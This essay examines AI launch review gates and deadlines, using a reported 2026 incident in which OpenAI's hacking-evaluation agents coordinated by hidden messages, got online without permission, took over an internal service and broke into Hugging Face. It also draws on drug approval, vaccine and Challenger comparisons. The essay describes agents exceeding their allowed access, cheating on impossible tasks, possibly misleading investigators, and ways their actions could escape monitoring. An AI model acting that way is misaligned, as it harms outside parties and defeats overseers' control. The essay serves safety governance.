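Someone should have the authority to block a particular launch, and it should be possible to find out who. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so it can object to a launch but cannot block it. The specialists for each risk report to Jain, so an outsider would want to know whether they can also take a concern directly to the group or to the board. A reviewer who can escalate concerns only through the product's manager has a weak veto, regardless of the formal policy.

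Someone more senior can overrule any reviewer's veto, and the record of how they have used that power is more informative than an organisation chart. A developer could publish how many times its leaders rejected a safety recommendation, with a reason for each. If they never did, the developer should also publish how many times reviewers recommended a delay, since the reviewers may never have objected.

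OpenAI can cite two past stops. A developer with none may have had safe models or an ineffective review. An assessment of a past stop should cover what the developer gave up, whether a rival had just released something better, and what changed before the model went ahead. Reviewers can more easily order a two-week delay to a model with no announced date than cancel a launch that customers are waiting for. If reviewers have never stopped anything, the developer could hold a rehearsal in which they order a halt and staff carry it out.

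Dates are the easiest evidence to check. An outsider can ask when executives fixed the launch date, when they told customers or sent invitations, when the last important test result arrived, and when the reviewers signed. With GPT-4o, the invitations reportedly went out before the tests. A large company has good reason to set a date in advance, since it has to book computing capacity and train its sales staff, but it matters whether a test result has ever moved the date. A developer can move a launch more easily if the date is provisional and it has another model ready to sell instead. Promising customers the new model by a certain day, before the review begins, makes the reviewers' work much harder.

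## When harm comes before the release review, as at OpenAI in 2026

The power to veto a launch can prevent only harm that would begin with the launch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. That model had no launch to postpone, and no release review would have examined it.

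### From the first sign to the second pause

Most of the dates up to July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission | Training continued |
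| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | – | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
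| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to the agents, and on July 20 to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs and informed Hugging Face |
| August 18 | – | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | – | Restarted its largest planned training run |
| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Stopped the run, then paused training of its most capable models |
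| October 1 | – | Resumed that training |

The attack came more than six weeks after OpenAI's first observation and two weeks after the June alert. The responders on June 27 already knew that the agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled the July 5 break-in did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. They repaired the damage they knew about, and the evaluations started again two days later. OpenAI admits that it escalated the early signs poorly. It writes in its post that some of them "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could" have.

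Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI learned of its own part in it. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part publicly on July 21.

It is less clear how much the attack caused the summer pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on July 28 that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). When OpenAI formally announced the pause three weeks later, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By then the company also had to worry about Astra's hacking skill. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says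 it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

The September date comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which cites OpenAI's account. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1. If the September date is right, the second pause lasted at most 11 days.

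### Whether haste was to blame

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

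Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic". The newspaper also reported that people had warned the company after early tests of a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and that the attack did not surprise staff.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. He is not quoted disputing the exchange with the executives. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses, but its reporters saw the employees' messages, so its report is stronger evidence than Newport's second-hand account.

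The emails do not settle the matter, though, because the executives were defending a release schedule and the model behind most of the attack was not on one. Haste could still have contributed if the teams testing that model were busy with others that had launch dates. Haste may also explain why the evaluations resumed so soon after July 5, but OpenAI has not said who made that decision or why.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, offered a broader explanation. He blamed "very bad security" and careless training, and said other AI companies were not much better. If he is right, more time would have helped only if OpenAI had spent it on security.

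### Whether the safeguards were in the wrong place

OpenAI puts more weight on where its safeguards were running. When customers use its models, instructions and filters reduce dangerous behaviour, and an automated reviewer checks the model's actions. None of these protections applied in the July evaluations. The evaluations also ran without the monitors that read models' written reasoning, which OpenAI used on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

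OpenAI told Forlini that it had always closely monitored its "highest risk workloads". These did not include an evaluation that asked agents to hack software with their usual protections switched off, and it is hard to see why. If OpenAI classified workloads by whether customers or employees were using the model, it would miss a test like this.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some of the safeguards. A filter that refuses hacking requests would make the model score below its actual ability. But a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't block the model's actions, so OpenAI could have kept it running with little effect on the results, unless information about the monitor reached the model and changed its behaviour.

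After the attack, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the monitors may do better on this incident than they would have done in July or would do on a different kind of incident.

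Even if an alert had been sent a day earlier, someone would still have needed to act on it. On June 27 a tool raised an alert and people investigated, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

### What each explanation predicts

If launch pressure was the main cause, incidents should cluster in the weeks before releases, and a slower schedule should reduce them even if the company changes little else. If the placement of safeguards was the main cause, incidents should happen wherever a capable model has tools and too little supervision, regardless of the launch schedule, and should continue until the safeguards cover all such work.

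The September incident offers a rough test. OpenAI had paused some training, moved staff to security and tightened its controls, but a research model still got onto the internet. DT Next reports that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. This fits the placement explanation better, since a slower summer had not closed all the gaps. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and released Astra within the previous month, so pressure on staff may well have returned.

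Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems after escaping tests, according to DT Next. This suggests OpenAI's schedule was not the only cause, although all four companies compete with each other and may all have hurried.

The employees' emails connect the two explanations. The employees asked for better monitoring during testing, which was the protection missing in July, and executives cited the schedule in response. Most likely, the safeguards did not cover the tests, and haste was part of the reason this was not fixed. A slower schedule would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to extend its monitoring.

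### Why a longer release review would not have helped

Doubling the length of every release review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would not have affected the research model, which had no release review. The other model involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, but it took part with its hacking filters switched off. A longer review of the version customers use would have revealed little about how safe it was to run the model without those filters in that test.

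Extra testing time could have made things worse, because hacking evaluations are part of the testing that informs release decisions. Some agents in the July evaluations had enough computing budget to run for many days, and OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. Two more weeks of the same tests, without better supervision, would have given the agents more opportunities to do harm.

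Time spent preparing the tests would have been more useful. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident came from that group. Redwood Research cites an estimate by the evaluation's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. Staff could have removed much of the reason for cheating by dropping these tasks or giving the agents an accepted way to report that a task could not be done.

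On paper, OpenAI had a gate before release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that the models may have crossed a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. But staff need hacking evaluations to find out whether a model has reached that level, so a pause triggered by the results cannot prevent harm during the evaluations themselves. The developer therefore has to contain these tests as if the model were as dangerous as it could plausibly be.

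Harm that comes before the release review is the main argument against treating release as the most important gate. Release made sense as the main gate when a model could do little without a user's help. An agent can act on other computers as soon as the developer gives it tools. That may happen months before release, or with a research model that is never released.

Release reviews are still needed, because release gives criminals access to the model and makes the model much harder to withdraw. A full review before every training experiment and evaluation would almost halt research, because developers run them constantly. A more practical rule is to require a review when a model becomes markedly more capable, when it gets new tools or network access, or when staff switch off a safeguard. The July evaluations would have met the last condition whatever OpenAI planned to do with the research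 model.

### Six days to investigate

The review that followed the attack was short too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had planned to spend two days there, ending on July 31, but OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 and for August 15 and 16, which made six days in all. METR has acknowledged that fully investigating an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

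For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got a much fuller set of 1,196 only on the last visit, and they had already seen some of those. Three people then had two days to study about 1,000 new transcripts, or roughly 170 per person per day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments.

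Nobody could read that much, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They considered AI help unavoidable in the time they had, but believed a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

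The extra visits improved the work. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a stage of the agents' project, but it belonged to one of the agents. They estimate that their final data covers a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board during the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the access, but a developer that kept to the original two days would have received a much weaker report with more mistakes.

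OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so more time would not have let the investigators settle the dispute over haste and placement. The agreed period began on June 26, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, so the investigators had almost none on the decision to let the evaluation continue on June 27, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.

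### Listing what a model can already reach

To find out whether a gate comes too late, a reviewer can list what the model is able to reach just before it. For the hypothetical coding agent that takes other people's passwords, the list might look like this:

| Next gate | What the agent can already reach | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Training machines and the internal services they share | A monitor on some training runs |
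| Internal use | The same services, with its filters switched off for testing | Nobody |
| Public release | The internet, staff messages, source code and stored passwords | A monitor and the security team |

By the time this agent comes up for release, it has already had access to almost everything it could use to cause harm on its own. The release review mainly controls who else can use it. The most urgent gap is in the second row, where the agent has fewer safeguards than at any other time and nobody is monitoring it. Before testing begins, the developer needs to have a monitor in place and someone with the authority to stop the test.

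The reviewer can't fill in the second column from settings alone. OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of its training environments, but agents got online anyway. So the reviewer should also write down what the model could reach if one barrier failed, and have testers try to get past each barrier. The third column needs testing too. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

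If staff see an agent using something not on its list, they should stop the run until they know how the agent reached it and have corrected the list. Under this rule, OpenAI would have stopped a run in late May.

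## What drug approval, vaccine trials and the Challenger launch show about review deadlines

The best evidence on the harm done by review deadlines comes from fields that adopted them long ago. In OpenAI's incidents of 2026, too many other things changed at the same time to tell how much harm a deadline did by itself, and nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison in which similar AI models got short and long reviews. US drug regulators have worked to deadlines since the 1990s, and researchers have compared hundreds of their decisions. The COVID-19 vaccines and the space shuttle Challenger are single cases, but their records show in detail how people handled safety evidence as a deadline approached.

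### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, and in return the FDA promised faster decisions. It gave itself six months to review a "priority" drug, one that significantly improves on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard one. The standard limit fell to 10 months after 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet the dates, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

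In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before their FDA review deadlines went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal that year. Carpenter then studied the question again with new co-authors and data covering a longer period.

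In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines had changed when drugs were approved. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, and when the limit fell to 10 months, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply.

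The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. The ranges in this table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| What happened after approval | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
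|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker discontinued a form of the drug | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for withdrawals is dramatic but very imprecise, since withdrawals are rare. The third result could easily be chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label, including the warnings, and consults outside experts on difficult drugs. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an expert committee. Near-deadline drugs seemed even less likely to do so, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. If they are right,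 drug reviews, like AI reviews, are most vulnerable in their last steps.

### The FDA's objections

FDA staff disputed the 2012 results as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the study had left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result), and they found what they called clear errors in the data. When they used a corrected data set and added the missing variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

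Carpenter's team had tried to deal with part of this problem in the original study by matching near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times and running the analysis in several ways. The results varied somewhat, but near-deadline drugs did not have significantly fewer problems in any version. Matching cannot correct errors in the data, so the complaint about those errors remains.

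A later FDA study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), used the agency's internal records to examine 219 drugs. Of these, 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. The study found no link between these events and the timing of the review. Drugs with a priority review were 3.5 times as likely to get a later boxed warning, but this doesn't show that six months was too short. Mezher (2017) reports in *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval* that these drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept greater risk.

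Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Suppose half the 219 drugs had come close to their deadline, and that this doubled their risk of withdrawal. We would then expect about seven withdrawals in that half and four in the other, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

Outside researchers have since found a smaller effect than Carpenter did. Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, according to the abstract reprinted in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Products approved near the review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, which included official safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. Products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

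Those two results are compatible. Reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear, so the short reviews probably include many easy cases. A review that ends just before its deadline is more likely to have been cut short. The length of an AI model's evaluation window therefore doesn't show whether the testers finished their work or ran out of time.

A deadline can also harm some decisions without making the whole system worse. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. The act set deadlines, but it also provided money for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. An AI developer that shortens its reviews without hiring more reviewers makes a harsher change than Congress did.

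The FDA's Clark Nardinelli co-wrote all the sceptical studies, and Carpenter co-wrote the two that started the argument, so work by people outside both groups deserves extra weight. Approvals clearly bunch before deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have more safety problems, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and Carpenter's figures may be too high.

### Rushing for a deadline that nobody set

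In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for the same pattern around dates with no official role in drug review. Drug regulators in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea each approved more drugs in December than in any other month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the US, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asian countries.

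The researchers knew of no regulator in the study with a year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. They think reviewers simply want to finish pending work before the year ends. In both the US and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the US result is only marginally significant with all controls included. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month had more problems.

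The researchers found no support for two other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, so reviewers did not appear to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more problems than the rest, so companies did not appear to be timing weak applications to arrive in a busy month. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure because popular drugs attract more of them, but adjusting the US figures for market size did not remove the pattern. The study also couldn't count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so it does not show that the rush did more harm than good.

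The clearest case of a deadline changing decisions is December, when drug agencies approved more drugs under the same written standards they applied all year. An AI developer could therefore follow every item in its safety policy and still make weaker decisions in the week before a launch or a holiday. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hold the drugs they approve in a rush and review them again in January.

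An AI developer can't easily repeat this research on its own record. The drug studies covered hundreds of products that stayed chemically the same after approval, and Downing and colleagues followed theirs for a median of almost 12 years. A developer might approve ten models in a year and replace most of them within months. The FDA can also legally refuse a drug, while reviewers at an AI company often can only recommend a delay. Reviewers with less power will probably find a deadline harder to resist, but the drug studies don't show how much harder.

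### How the COVID-19 vaccines got faster

Vaccines usually take years to develop. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine in July 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on December 11. Governments and companies saved time mainly by changing the order of the work and accepting the risk of wasting money.

| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
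| Phases of human testing | One phase ends before the next begins | Phases overlapped |
| Manufacturing | Large-scale production waits for good results | Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked |
| Regulator's reading of the data | Starts with a complete application | Started as parts of the data arrived |
| Large trial with a placebo group | Tens of thousands of volunteers | Kept |
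| Safety follow-up | Typically six months or more before full approval | A median of two months for emergency use |

If a vaccine had failed, the early manufacturing would have wasted a lot of money, but nobody would have received an untested dose. The US government paid for much of this work at several companies, including Moderna. Pfizer paid for its own development and had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on authorisation.

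The main trials were also quick because the virus was spreading fast. Each trial compared the number of people who fell ill in the vaccine and placebo groups, so it could end once enough people had caught the disease. In the Pfizer trial, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group became ill. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). If the virus had been spreading more slowly, the same trial would have taken much longer, regardless of the company's funding.

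Safety follow-up did get shorter, as the last row of the table shows. A median of two months means at least half the volunteers had been followed for two months after their final dose. The FDA chose this period because most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. It also wanted time to see whether protection lasted beyond the body's first response.

The two-month wait was a compromise with risks on both sides. COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by mid-November, so waiting risked more deaths. The trials were also too small to detect very rare harms. If none of n people in a trial has a particular reaction, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. With 20,000 vaccinated volunteers, that rules out only reactions more common than about 1 in 7,000. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, after millions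 of people had been vaccinated.

### How the two-month requirement survived

The vaccine trials were running just before the US presidential election of November 3, 2020, and President Trump wanted a vaccine by then. In September, newspapers reported that the FDA planned to require the two months of follow-up, which would make a vaccine before the election very unlikely. The FDA sent its guidance to the White House for review, where it stalled. On October 5, the New York Times reported that officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, were blocking it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reports that two unnamed officials denied this and said the guidance had gone through the normal process.

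The next day the FDA published the criteria anyway, in a package of documents for its vaccine advisory committee, which was due to meet on October 22. The White House approved the formal guidance shortly afterwards, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. That evening Trump called the rules "just another political hit job", as quoted in AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

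The 18-page guidance was nonbinding, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020), but it still had force. The FDA had already told the drugmakers what it expected, according to BioPharma Dive, so they could plan for it whether or not the White House approved the document. In September, nine drugmakers had publicly promised not to seek approval before large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. Once the criteria were public, everyone would have noticed an exception for one company.

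The requirement also delayed Pfizer's application. The company's chief executive had said it might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. In mid-October he announced that Pfizer would not apply before the third week of November, because it needed the safety data. It applied on November 20.

The FDA set specific evidence requirements before it saw any company's results. It asked for at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, in addition to the two months of follow-up. A vague requirement for "adequate" safety data would have been much easier to negotiate down in October. An AI developer could similarly decide which one or two checks are decisive for a model, protect the time for those, and let everything else overlap.

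AI developers will find it harder to agree on the decisive check, though. Vaccine researchers already knew how to run a placebo trial and what to count, and participants were exposed to the virus in daily life. No single experiment can settle whether an AI agent will misuse its access. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that vaccines don't pose. The financial pressures differ too. A government that pays for doses that may be thrown away relieves the company of some of that pressure. An AI developer that books computing capacity and trains its sales staff before the review ends bears the cost itself, which gives it one more reason to want a favourable result.

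### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold and were slow to close it.

In a telephone conference the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far below that. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers disputed the advice. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

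Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching, although their engineers still objected.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that he and his colleagues had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that night that it was not ready. Lund described the same reversal. The engineers had no such proof, because no shuttle had ever flown in that much cold.

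The engineers also had only a few hours to prepare their charts. The discussion focused on earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and since damage had occurred on both a cold day and a warm one, temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had shown heat damage, while every colder launch had. NASA's records already contained the evidence for the engineers' warning, but nobody had put it together in time.

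In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. NASA's reviewers routinely attacked contractors' data, and she argues that they treated the advice against launching like any other engineering claim. If she is right, managers can reverse the burden of proof without deciding to, by asking for equally hard data from both sides, because a warning about untested conditions will have less data behind it.

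The burden of proof matters more when a review is short, because a shorter review leaves more models that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and a delay would prevent it. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. After a hurried review, the reviewers think the chance is about 10%. They can't prove that the model is dangerous, since it is probably fine, and the managers can't show that it is safe. The company will launch if it requires proof of danger to delay, and wait if it requires evidence of safety to launch.

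AI developers have handled such uncertainty both ways. OpenAI restricted work on Astra without waiting for proof of danger, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. Anthropic did not delay Claude Opus 4.6 when Apollo's test was inconclusive, though it had other evidence about the model.

### How O-ring damage became normal

Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance explains why NASA's managers were so hard to persuade. People see a fault that the design does not allow, and no disaster follows. They study it, find a reason to think it is tolerable, and treat it as expected the next time. They then compare a slightly worse fault with what they have come to expect instead of with the original design, so the departure looks small.

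The boosters' designers intended to keep hot gas from ever damaging the O-rings. Engineers first found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. That flight returned safely, as did later flights with more damage. In January 1985, soot got past a main seal on the coldest launch yet, and that April a main seal burned through completely. After each discovery, engineers explained the damage and judged that the joint still had a margin of safety, partly because it had a backup seal.

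In July 1985 NASA formally listed the joint as a problem that had to be resolved before another launch. Managers then waived this restriction for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The most senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the restriction, the waivers or the engineers' objections the night before. The waivers met NASA's requirement to address the problem on paper before each flight. In the terms used for AI reviews, managers carried the same review debt from flight to flight without reducing it.

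OpenAI's response to the early signs of the Hugging Face attack partly resembles the slow normalisation Vaughan describes, since work continued after each sign. But the six weeks before the attack were a short time for a new habit to form, and the leaders who handled the later signs had not taken in the first ones. That is closer to the Rogers Commission's finding that warnings had failed to reach top managers. Normalisation is a greater danger over several generations of models, if each one gets past a barrier in testing without causing harm.

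A developer can watch for it by keeping the original limit on record. When staff accept an exception, they can compare it with that limit as well as with the last exception. They can also count how many times they have renewed the same waiver.

The Challenger launch is weaker evidence than the drug studies about how often deadlines cause harm. Investigators studied it closely because it ended in disaster, and NASA had launched other shuttles under pressure without losing one. NASA had records from 24 earlier flights with much the same booster joint, so a careful analyst could have found the effect of cold in them. A new AI model has no such history, and it may change between the test and the release. Someone who wants to dismiss a warning can point out that it came from an earlier checkpoint, and the engineer who raised it would need more testing time to show that the flaw is still there.

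## Rules that tie each step to finished checks instead of dates

A completion rule names what staff must finish before the next step may begin. A developer can set the rule months before a launch, while nobody is under pressure to go ahead, and so settle early who has the burden of proof. If a check is still open on the planned day, the next step doesn't begin, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.

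### Deciding what "finished" means

"Red-team exercise complete" is a poor completion rule because a two-day exercise satisfies it as well as a ten-day one. A better rule specifies which version of the model the team must test, how long the tasks must run, what must happen to each finding, and whether an inconclusive result counts.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this to medical trials, where researchers write down what will count as success before they see any results. The paper would let a rule include the "explicit acceptance of defined uncertainties", since no review of a frontier model answers every question. A developer probably needs that option, but it is the easiest way around the rule, because a manager can accept in a minute an uncertainty that a tester would need a week to resolve. The rule should therefore require whoever accepts an uncertainty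 to sign for it and give a reason.

OpenAI has used "no" as the default on a small scale since the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for when its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, before the attack on Hugging Face, responders investigated an alert and advised that the run could continue. If that alert had counted as serious under the newer rule, they would have had to show that it was false, which they could not have done.

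The stricter approach adds expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that much of the work on Astra and on hacking stayed paused until it could meet the tougher standard. OpenAI had set a condition for restarting that work instead of a date.

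A release rule should require few checks, because each one can cause a delay. If each check has a 10% chance of running late for a harmless reason, such as broken software, at least one of four checks will be late 34% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to 65%, and managers who face a harmless delay at most launches will soon get used to granting exceptions.

The best evidence for completion rules comes from the COVID-19 vaccines, where the two-month safety requirement stayed in place despite pressure from the White House. The December drug approvals are evidence against relying on such rules too much, since regulators appear to have made weaker decisions under unchanged standards. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that determined people can game any rule if a company lacks a strong safety culture. He quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of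 OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, and who also thinks the problem goes deeper than specific rules or laws. They may be right, but a written rule still helps because it makes an exception visible to people who weren't involved in the decision.

### Safety cases during training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

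According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines require senior managers to review a run's safety case, and each of them can veto the run. They include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

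Some proposals concern the quality of evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Read literally, they might not cover a separate hacking evaluation like the one in July, although OpenAI's monitoring rule from August does cover such evaluations.

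Three vetoes offer less protection than they seem to if their holders share a schedule and a boss. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would matter under time pressure, because a blocked attempt is easy to dismiss when it does no harm.

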